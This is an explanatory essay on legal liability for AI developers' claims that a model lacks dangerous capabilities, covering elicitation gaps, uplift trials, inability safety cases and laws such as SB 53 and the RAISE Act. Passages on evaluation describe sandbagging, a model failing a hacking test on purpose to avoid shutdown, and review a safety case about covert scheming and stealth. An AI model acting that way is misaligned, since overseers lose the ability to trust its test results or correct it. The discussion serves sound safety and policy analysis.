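# Liability for claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

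## What does a developer assert when it says a model lacks a dangerous capability?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. They describe the tests and results in a system card, a report released with the model. Many of the results are absence claims, statements that the model cannot do the dangerous thing or cannot do it well enough to reach a given threshold. Regulators, customers and investors rely on absence claims, and California and New York have passed laws under which a developer can face penalties for some false ones. Testing can support an absence claim but cannot prove it, so an honest developer may publish one that a later user or a better test shows to be wrong.

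On September 1, 2026, the AI company Anthropic made a typical absence claim about its language model Claude Mythos 5.1, writing in its *System Card* (2026), "We have determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold." On its own, this sentence tells a reader very little. The reader has to use definitions elsewhere in the card to work out which capability is meant, who would be using it, what it is compared with, what level it would have to reach, and how much effort went into eliciting it.

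CB-2 is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's safety framework calls for extra safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety framework as a developer's plan for assessing and mitigating the risks of its AI systems. Anthropic's CB-2 covers novel chemical and biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A lower threshold, CB-1, covers known weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, because the model may significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use such a weapon. The claim that the model lacks CB-2 capability is therefore much narrower than a claim that it is no help with biological weapons.

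The CB-2 definition compares a well-resourced team that uses the model with the same team if it had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Uplift is the improvement in a person's ability to do a harmful task with the model, compared with using the other tools that person has. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes one way to measure it. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, a second group also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with the Claude 4 models scored much higher. A model can give a lot of uplift over a search engine and none over a good virologist, so a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability has no definite meaning unless it states the comparison.

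The level of capability that a developer denies is harder to define. To cross CB-2, a model must "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise along the whole path from design to deployment. Anthropic asked experts to rate Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it level with a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for a world-leading expert. But the model passed a benchmark for notable capability on both of the automated tests that Anthropic ties to CB-2. In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered pathogen, graders also could not reliably tell the plans of generalist biologists using the model from those of specialists. Anthropic concluded from the evidence as a whole that the model's weaknesses, chiefly a shortage of new ideas and poor strategic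 judgement, kept it below the threshold. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the next model, Mythos 5.2, also belonged below CB-2, but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

Test results also depend on elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model can give through prompting, tools, more computing time or further training. Anthropic generally gave its human testers an earlier version of Mythos 5.1, trained without the usual refusals, along with web search and research tools. In one automated test of RNA sequence design, the model had eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Anthropic reported that better prompting and tooling fixed some of the model's weaknesses, but that gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort".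 The sentence about the threshold includes none of these details and no date.

### One demonstration against any number of failures

Spelled out, an absence claim has the form "no available method makes this model do X". Let E be the set of all available ways of using the model, each a combination of prompts, tools, computing time and further training. Let P(e) be the performance that a method e draws out, and L the level that counts as dangerous. Then:

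- the capability is present if P(e) ≥ L for at least one e in E;
- the capability is absent if P(e) < L for every e in E.

Logicians call the second form a universal negative. A single method in E that reaches L refutes it, but a failed attempt rules out only one method, and E is far too large to test in full. A developer tries some subset T and reports the best result, which can't exceed the best result in E. Testing therefore gives only a lower bound on the model's capability, while a claim of absence requires an upper bound. The difference between the best result in T and the best result in E is called the elicitation gap.

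A claim that a model has a capability is harder for later evidence to overturn. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 it had set as a mark of notable capability. If the runs happened and the graders marked them correctly, later findings cannot change the fact that the model reached those scores.

A single success can refute a claim that a model is unable to break into a server, but it does not by itself refute a claim that a model gives no uplift in making a weapon, because someone who made one with the model's help might have managed without it. To refute a claim about uplift, a critic needs a controlled comparison or a case in which the user plainly lacked the skill.

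The date of a claim also matters, because E grows as people invent better prompts and tools, even if the model never changes. Suppose a developer denies in September that its model has a capability, and someone shows the following March that it does. If "available" meant available in September, the denial may have been true at the time. If it meant available at any time during the model's use, the denial was false from the start. Most absence claims don't specify the period, but Buhl and colleagues would require it. In their sketch of a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting), the developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tooling, plus gains from a stated amount of further training, and must write a new safety case once that allowance runs out.

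### The ladder of wordings

Developers choose among wordings that differ in what a later discovery could contradict. It helps to rank them from most to least open to contradiction.

The strongest claim is one with no qualification. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) states that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not give novices "enough assistance to develop such weapons", meaning new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. That would be false if even one novice developed such a weapon because of the model's help. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) has a softer example, that the model "offers minimal uplift" to actors with low to medium resources compared with what they can find on the web. "Minimal" is open to argument, but a trial in which such people did far better with the model than with the web would contradict the claim.

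The next weaker claim is that a model falls below a threshold. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 3 Pro "did not reach any of our FSF CCLs", the Critical Capability Levels in its safety framework. Only a demonstration that the model reaches a defined level would show this to be false, and the developer writes the definition. A threshold claim can be true even if the model gives threat actors a great deal of help. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model to be below CB-2 but added that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to its policy. Anyone who wants to show that a threshold claim was wrong therefore has to find the definition that applied when the claim was made.

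The next rung down is the statement of belief. Right before its flat sentence about novices, Anthropic wrote, "We judge that Claude Opus 4.6 is not yet at the level" of giving uplift to better-equipped actors. It also wrote that it considered the uplift from a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, to be limited, and it noted some uncertainty. Taken literally, such a sentence is false only if the company did not hold the view. Demonstrating the capability would show that the view was mistaken, but not that the company didn't hold it. Readers will also assume, though, that the company had some basis for the view. One document can mix rungs. In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic "judged" the model to be short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". A few pages later it had "determined" the same thing without mentioning uncertainty, so each side in a lawsuit would quote the version that helped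 its case.

A scoped claim is about named tests. Google DeepMind wrote that its results from red-teaming (experts playing the attacker), open-ended questions, an outside trial and other external testing "do not show evidence" that Gemini 3 Pro would give certain actors enough uplift to cause additional severe harm. That claim is false if the results did show such evidence, or if nobody ran the tests as described. Discovering a dangerous capability later would not make it false. A scoped claim can also be true but give the reader very little information. Anthropic reported a 2024 laboratory pilot in which it saw no evidence of uplift. The pilot had eight participants and fairly basic tasks, and the people with only the internet also did surprisingly well. Anthropic disclosed these details, without which the result would have sounded reassuring, and conceded that the study was not strong evidence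 either way.

A non-committal claim is hard to contradict. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said of Astra, a model still in development, that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Under OpenAI's framework, "Critical" means, among other things, that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold. The August statement was true, but it would also have been true if Astra had not met the threshold.

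Under the safety frameworks, writing "cannot rule out" has practical consequences, so the phrase is not always evasive. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Google DeepMind adds safeguards to any model that it cannot place below a threshold. In the system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It applied the safeguards for that level of capability anyway. A developer that wanted to avoid adding safeguards would prefer a firmer denial. Still, readers cannot tell from the wording alone whether a developer chose it out of caution or for legal convenience.

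At the lowest level, the developer publishes nothing. Fortune (2025) reported in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, Google's name for this kind of report. A spokesperson told the magazine on April 2 that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but none had appeared a week later. A developer that publishes nothing makes no claim that could be false, so it can only break a duty or a promise to publish. Google had promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations.

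A claim on the upper two rungs describes the model, while a claim lower down describes what the developer believes, what its tests found or what it cannot exclude. This affects who can catch an error. Anyone with access to a model can test the first kind of claim by trying to make the model do what its developer called impossible. Showing that a company did not believe its own stated judgement, or left out a bad result, requires its internal records, which usually come to light through a whistleblower, a regulator's demand or a lawsuit.

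### Liability for the statement and liability for the harm

Laws against false statements protect different people, but whoever brings a case usually has to prove some version of the same elements. In the CB-2 example, suppose that in 2027 a team uses Mythos 5.1 in place of the rare specialist.

The first issue is whether the statement was false, which courts generally judge as of the day the speaker made it. The 2027 event is evidence about what was true in September 2026, and its weight depends on how much the team's methods had improved in between. A literally true statement can also count as false if it misleads. A developer that reported four reassuring tests but omitted a fifth, alarming one would be making a misleading statement even if it scoped its wording carefully.

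The statement must also be material, meaning it would matter to a reasonable person in the audience making a decision. A claim about CB-2 probably meets this standard easily, since the safeguards on the model depend on it. A small error in a minor benchmark score might not meet it.

State of mind is what the speaker knew or should have known. Some laws impose liability for a false statement however careful the speaker was. Others require carelessness, and the most demanding require that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored signs that it was. State of mind matters a great deal for absence claims, because a developer can test diligently, report honestly and still be wrong. For a statement of belief, state of mind and falsity are nearly the same question, because whether the statement is true depends largely on what the speaker thought.

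The remedy comes last, and may be a fine, compensation, or an order to stop or correct the statement. Private parties seeking compensation must normally also show that the false statement caused them a loss, and often that they relied on it.

Liability for harm requires an injury. Someone hurt by the 2027 team might sue Anthropic for carelessness in releasing or guarding the model, or for supplying a defective product. The claimant would have to show that Anthropic caused the injury even though a criminal user acted in between, which is difficult. The system card's contents would be secondary, since Anthropic could lose such a case even if it had published nothing or only accurate statements. By contrast, some laws let a regulator penalise a developer for falsely claiming that a model lacks a capability, even if nobody has ever misused that capability. The two kinds of liability overlap when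 the claim helped cause the injury, for instance because a customer read it and dropped its own precautions.

To reduce its risk of liability for harm, a developer mostly has to change the model, the safeguards or who has access. It can reduce its risk of liability for a statement by testing more thoroughly first or by making a weaker claim, which costs much less.

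## How far can testing show that a capability is absent?

A developer that runs a test many times without a single success can calculate an upper bound on the model's success rate on that test. If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n unless n is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

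If a model fails all 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 1%. A 1% rate would still produce about 10,000 successes in a million attempts, and one person who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a success. No number of trials can lower it to zero, which a flat claim that the capability is absent would require.

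The bound also applies only to attempts that resemble the trials. Suppose the 300 trials were really ten prompts, run thirty times each, and that each prompt either always works or never does. The developer then has only ten independent observations, and the bound on the share of prompts that work is 26%. Even that bound is too generous to the developer, because people who want a dangerous result don't pick prompts at random. They look for a method that works, and once one person has found it, others can copy it. If the success rate was 0.5% with the testers' methods and is 70% with a method that someone invents a month later, the developer's calculation was correct for the testers' methods but can't be used to estimate the success rate of the new one.

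### The elicitation gap

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case in which tests greatly understated a model's capability. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting flaws in software, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo originally exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and feeds the results back to it. The model then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, but the case is still instructive because the model itself did not change. Repeating the original test would have measured the 5% more precisely without showing what the model could do with different scaffolding.

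Most of that gap came from tools, and the last 29 points came from extra attempts, which amount to more computing time. Further training can also widen a gap. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) lists fine-tuning (further training on a specific set of examples) among the methods that can dramatically improve a model's performance on a task.

A test can also miss a capability because the people using the model fail to draw it out. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices problems from eight sets of biology tests relevant to biosecurity. Some had only the internet, and others also had several leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).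 But the models working alone often did better than the people using them. On the question-and-answer tests, the models got only a plain prompt with no worked examples, while the novices had ample time and could check one model against another. A developer that looked only at the novices' scores would have underestimated what the models could do.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For instance, it could recognise a test of hacking skill and fail it to avoid being shut down. The 3/n bound then cannot be relied on, even if the test tasks match real ones perfectly, because the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of this, and that it was less relevant to misuse than to a model pursuing its own aims. That seems right, since a human attacker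 would also have to get the model to perform.

### What trials with people can rule out

Two studies published in January 2024 established the design that developers still use for trials of uplift, although the models tested are now obsolete. The studies also show how easily a weak result can be overstated.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists' version did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants completed five written tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average and the students 0.25 points higher,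 but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants it could have detected only very large effects, yet it summarised the finding as "at most a mild uplift".

For the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had twelve teams of three people play attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member, and eight experts scored their plans for feasibility. Three extra teams with other backgrounds all had a model. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a model, and concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of summer 2023. However, the study could have detected only an enormous effect,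 because only four plans came from teams without a model and the researchers thought that differences between the teams' members probably mattered much more than access to a model did.

Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both organisations may have overstated their results. RAND had announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. It based this general claim on a planning exercise with a handful of teams. The narrower claim, that RAND found no significant difference between its groups, was true.

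The largest laboratory trial so far shows more precisely what a null result cannot rule out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off (77 people). For eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

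The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with the models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. Here it runs from the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6, which would raise 6.6% to about 17%. "No significant difference" means only that the interval includes 1, the value for no effect.

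The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

The other results mostly suggested some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The gap was larger, and significant, among people who attended almost every session. More of the people with models also got through 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that people were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task with AI help, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this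 analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but it makes better use of the data.

To show that a model gives no meaningful uplift, a developer has to decide beforehand how large an effect would be meaningful, and then show that the whole interval lies below that threshold. If the threshold had been a tripling of the success rate, the trial would support a claim of absence for these novices, tasks and models, since both ranges end at 2.62. The same data would not support the claim if the threshold had been a doubling. When a developer denies "meaningful uplift" in a system card without giving a number, readers can't tell how large an effect it has ruled out.

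The result also depends on the participants' task. Zhang and colleagues used many of the same models as Hong and colleagues and found a fourfold improvement in on-screen tasks, with an interval well above 1. Their evidence would have refuted an unqualified statement that the models of mid-2025 gave novices no uplift in biology, which the laboratory trial alone could not have done.

Null results can go out of date quickly. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues re-examined participants' chat records and notebooks from the 2025 trial, which many readers had taken as evidence that hands-on skill was the barrier. In the DNA task, 56 people in the group with models appeared to have requested the right materials, but only 12 succeeded. Many of the 56 had requested several candidate pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. By the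 new count, 29 had the right pieces and the right method, so up to 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded at the bench, instead of about 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the null result to bad advice from the models, and found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. They can't say how many of the people without a workable plan would have failed at the bench even with one. Still, a developer releasing a model now could not safely rely on the 2025 result.

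Running a new trial for every model is hardly practical. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to reflections by one of its researchers published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The researcher also suspects that such trials may understate real-world capability, because participants can be slow to learn how to use the models and outsiders may take months to build helpful tools around them. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. However, people who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, so it is unclear whether better training would have helped much.

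### Inability safety cases

No single test settles whether a model lacks a capability, so a developer has to combine several into an argument. In an inability safety case, the developer argues that the model could not do the harmful task even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for making this argument about cyberattacks.

1. The developer states its conclusion, that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and splits attacks into conventional and novel ones. It cannot list novel attacks in advance. For these it relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and a plan for taking the model offline in an emergency.
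2. For conventional attacks, it draws up risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. It tests at least the easiest, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
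3. It chooses proxy tasks, which are practical to run and should track the real ability. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Ideally the developer measures how people at each skill level do on the exercises, and sets the threshold from their scores.
4. It runs the tasks in more than one way, for example with the model working by itself and with a person using it, and shows that the results stay below the threshold.
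5. It argues that its testers drew out the model's full ability. For the most demanding risk models, they would keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until more work brought little gain. The developer also has to address sandbagging.

At each stage the developer writes down "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail. For instance, the list of risk models may be incomplete because some attack methods are secret. A government might have a private collection of software flaws and be able to fine-tune the model better than the developer could.

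The template still relies on a universal negative, because each step comes with a side-claim that the developer has left out nothing important, such as a risk model or a way of running the test. Goemans and colleagues offer evidence for some of these side-claims but assume others, including that they have identified every key source of under-elicitation. The template does let a critic see where the argument is weak. If someone later gets the model to do what its developer said it couldn't, it should also be possible to find out which step was wrong and whether the developer had flagged the weakness. The worked example is dated, because a developer with a model like OpenAI's Astra, which meets a threshold far above apprentice level, has to argue from its safeguards rather than from a lack of capability.

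### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model used internally would need two abilities to cause such harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own position and of how people oversee it. The company's tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

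Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praised the company for setting out its argument unusually clearly and releasing its tests, but they could not tell exactly what it was claiming. The company had not defined "severe harm" or specified whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. It also had not said whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers also wanted it to explain what later behaviour would invalidate the case, since developers are actively trying to improve many of the abilities that underlie scheming.

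The reviewers disputed Google DeepMind's premise about stealth with examples of human error. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes of a bad software release. Nobody in either case needed to hide anything. These examples weaken the premise less than the reviewers suggest. Both were accidents, whereas the safety case was about deliberate sabotage, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike example does show that one accepted change can do great damage under ordinary oversight, and Google DeepMind had supported its contrary premise with little more than an analogy to human employees.

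In their review, Barrett and colleagues judged that the stealth tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed. They judged that the same tests only weakly supported the broader claim the company wanted to base on them, that the model lacked such stealth in actual use. They reached similar conclusions about situational awareness.

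The reviewers also faulted Google DeepMind for not proving that the model had not sandbagged. This is hard to do, because it means proving a second universal negative to support the first. They applied the standard they thought right for a deployment decision, although it was unclear whether the company had used the case to make one or had published the case only as research. The weaknesses they found in the definitions would matter either way.

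### Can a margin serve as an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart hold that tests of a model's behaviour, however thorough, cannot establish an upper bound on its capabilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out its best performance. This is correct for a strict bound, but a developer can reply that a big enough margin is sufficient. The developer then argues that the best score its testers obtained, plus an allowance for what others might add later, is below the level that counts as dangerous. Goemans and colleagues suggest conservative thresholds for this reason, so that a rise in real-world performance need not mean real-world danger. Buhl and colleagues' safety case includes an allowance for future gains for the same reason.

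The conclusion then depends on G, which the developer has to estimate from past experience. Gains are often gradual, and a modest allowance will cover them, but GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71% would have required an allowance of 66 percentage points. With an allowance that large, a developer could seldom claim that any capability was absent.

A more direct check is to fine-tune the model on good solutions to the dangerous task and see how far it improves. If it still falls well short, an attacker with similar data and less computing power will probably fail too. Fine-tuning can also expose sandbagging, since a model that has been performing below its ability should improve abruptly. Barnett and Thiergart accept that fine-tuning might work where people can supply the training examples, as with known software flaws, but object that nobody has examples of skills beyond human ability. Goemans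 and colleagues concede that the testers' examples may be worse than an attacker's or may not suit the model.

The two positions are closer than they first appear. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle settle questions of misuse if the testers are better than any attacker at drawing out dangerous abilities, but they thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 fell short of this. Testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training and the freedom to fine-tune it. These are probably enough against amateurs but may not be against a government. A model acting on its own might also use abilities that no human had managed to draw out.

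Developers are losing the absence claims that are easiest to support. Anthropic no longer makes one about known weapons for Mythos 5.1, and its remaining denial, on CB-2, concerns well-resourced teams, over whom its testers have much less of an advantage. The testers' advantages also depend on attackers not having the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a thief steals them, attackers can fine-tune the model as freely as the testers did. The developer also can't withdraw the copies when its allowance for future gains runs out.

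## Which laws can punish a false absence claim?

At least seven laws could apply to a false absence claim. They differ most in how they treat a developer that tested carefully and was still mistaken. The AI laws in California and New York ban false statements but exempt those that were honest and reasonable. Under federal securities law, a company may have to compensate investors for even an innocent error in the document it uses to sell them shares.

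| Law | Who is liable | Which statements | Fault and defences | Who can sue | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026 | Frontier developers, but fines only for those with revenue above $500 million | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management; for large developers, also about compliance with their safety framework | Good-faith exception for honest and reasonable statements | California's Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
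| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California | New York's Attorney General | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Any business | Statements likely to deceive the public | No fault needed | Public prosecutors; private parties who lost money or property | $2,500 per violation in public suits; restitution; court orders |
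| FTC Act, section 5 | Most businesses | Material claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers | No intent needed; adequate evidence at the time is the main defence | Federal Trade Commission | Usually an order, then over $50,000 per breach of it |
| Rule 10b-5 | Anyone who misleads investors, including private companies | Material misstatements and half-truths connected with trading in securities | Intent or recklessness | Securities and Exchange Commission; investors | Damages; civil penalties |
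| Securities Act, section 11 | The company selling shares, its directors and its underwriters | Material errors and omissions in a registration statement | No fault needed for the company; others can show they investigated with care | Buyers of the registered shares | Damages, up to the offering price |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission's requests | Intent or negligence | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

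### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The two state laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Neither law covers a claim about a model trained with less computation, however capable the model is.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, reproduced by Public.Law, bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. A large frontier developer, one whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, also may not mislead people about whether it has implemented and complied with its safety framework. The ban on statements about risk covers smaller developers too, but only large ones face fines.

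Under the good-faith exception, neither ban applies to a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances." A developer has to meet both conditions, so the exception does not protect one that sincerely believed its claim but hardly tested the model, or one that tested well but privately doubted the result. The standard is therefore close to ordinary carelessness. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), legislators added the exception late to meet opponents' objections. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits, which would have been required from 2030.

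Suppose again that a team uses Mythos 5.1 in 2027 in place of a rare specialist, contrary to Anthropic's claim about CB-2. Anthropic would argue that the claim was reasonable, citing its expert ratings and its long efforts at elicitation. The Attorney General would reply that the model had passed a benchmark for notable capability on both automated tests tied to CB-2. Neither law specifies who must prove reasonableness, though courts usually put the burden on the party that relies on an exception. Anthropic would probably lose the protection if it repeated the claim after learning what the team had done.

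Large developers can't avoid these laws by saying nothing. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, which can go in a system card. The maximum fine for failing to publish is the same as for a false statement. Google's delay in publishing a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 would probably break SB 53 today, if that model was above the computing threshold. But the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, so a developer that honestly reports that its tests were inconclusive has complied.

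SB 53 also makes it easier to find out what a developer knew when it made a claim. It protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General. It also requires a developer that redacts part of a published document to keep the full version for five years.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly identical wording on false statements and the same exception, but its fine for repeat violations is higher. It expressly creates no right for private parties to sue. The act probably doesn't cover a claim that a developer made in 2026 unless the developer repeats it after the act takes effect. It also leaves duties under other laws in place, including those under the state's general ban on deceptive business practices.

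### Is a claim about capability a statement about catastrophic risk?

Neither state has a separate ban on false statements about what a model can do, so an Attorney General would normally have to show that an absence claim was a statement about catastrophic risk. Both laws define this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

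- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Other parts of SB 53 suggest that many absence claims do count. A large developer's framework has to describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and its transparency report has to summarise the results. "Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold" is one such result. An earlier version of the bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but legislators merged that definition into the one for catastrophic risk. The more natural reading of this change is that they saw dangerous capabilities as part of catastrophic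 risk. However, the committee described the change as a narrowing, so a developer could argue that legislators meant to leave out statements about capability alone.

Even on that reading, the definition leaves out some important absence claims. In the worked example by Goemans and colleagues, the developer denies that its model lets a technical non-expert attack infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. If that denial were false, it would probably fall outside both bans on statements about risk, because a person directs the attack. A claim that a model gives novices no help with weapons would be covered more clearly if it denied expert-level help.

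The laws also exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of models that includes large language models. This is a little like comparing a model with the internet in an uplift trial, but the exclusion depends on the form of the information, not on how much a person gains from it. A protocol that the model copies from a journal would be excluded even if a novice would never have found it. Advice on why that novice's own experiment had failed would probably not be excluded, since nobody had published it. Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold improvement among people who had the internet as well as the models, which suggests that a model can add a great deal to public information.

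A developer could also rely on the word "foreseeable" in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. If someone discovers a dangerous capability with a method that nobody could have anticipated, the developer can argue that no catastrophic risk, as defined, existed when it made the claim. The statement "this model poses no catastrophic risk" might then have been legally true, even though the model had the capability all along. The statement "this model cannot do X" would still have been false, but the developer could argue that it was not about a catastrophic risk. This argument would not help a developer that lied about its test results, because those results would make the risk foreseeable. For an honest developer, the argument overlaps with the good-faith exception. They differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof, since the Attorney General has to prove that the statement was about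 a catastrophic risk, while the developer would probably have to prove that the exception applies.

An Attorney General could avoid much of this difficulty by using the ban on false statements about a large developer's compliance with its framework. If a company wrote that it had assessed a model under its framework and found it below a threshold, but had skipped a test that the framework required, the state could challenge the company's description of the assessment without having to show that the model was dangerous.

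### Consumer-protection law

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice is fraudulent, the state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that the business meant to deceive anyone or was careless.

A system card could well fall under this law. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court allowed a UCL suit over Nike's factual statements about working conditions in the factories that made its products, even though Nike made them in press releases and letters rather than ordinary advertisements. A card is likewise a company's factual account of its own business. It is less clear whether an absence claim about biological weapons would matter to customers, since few of them choose a chatbot based on whether it can design a pathogen. A business that gives an AI agent access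 to its network has more reason to care about absence claims about hacking.

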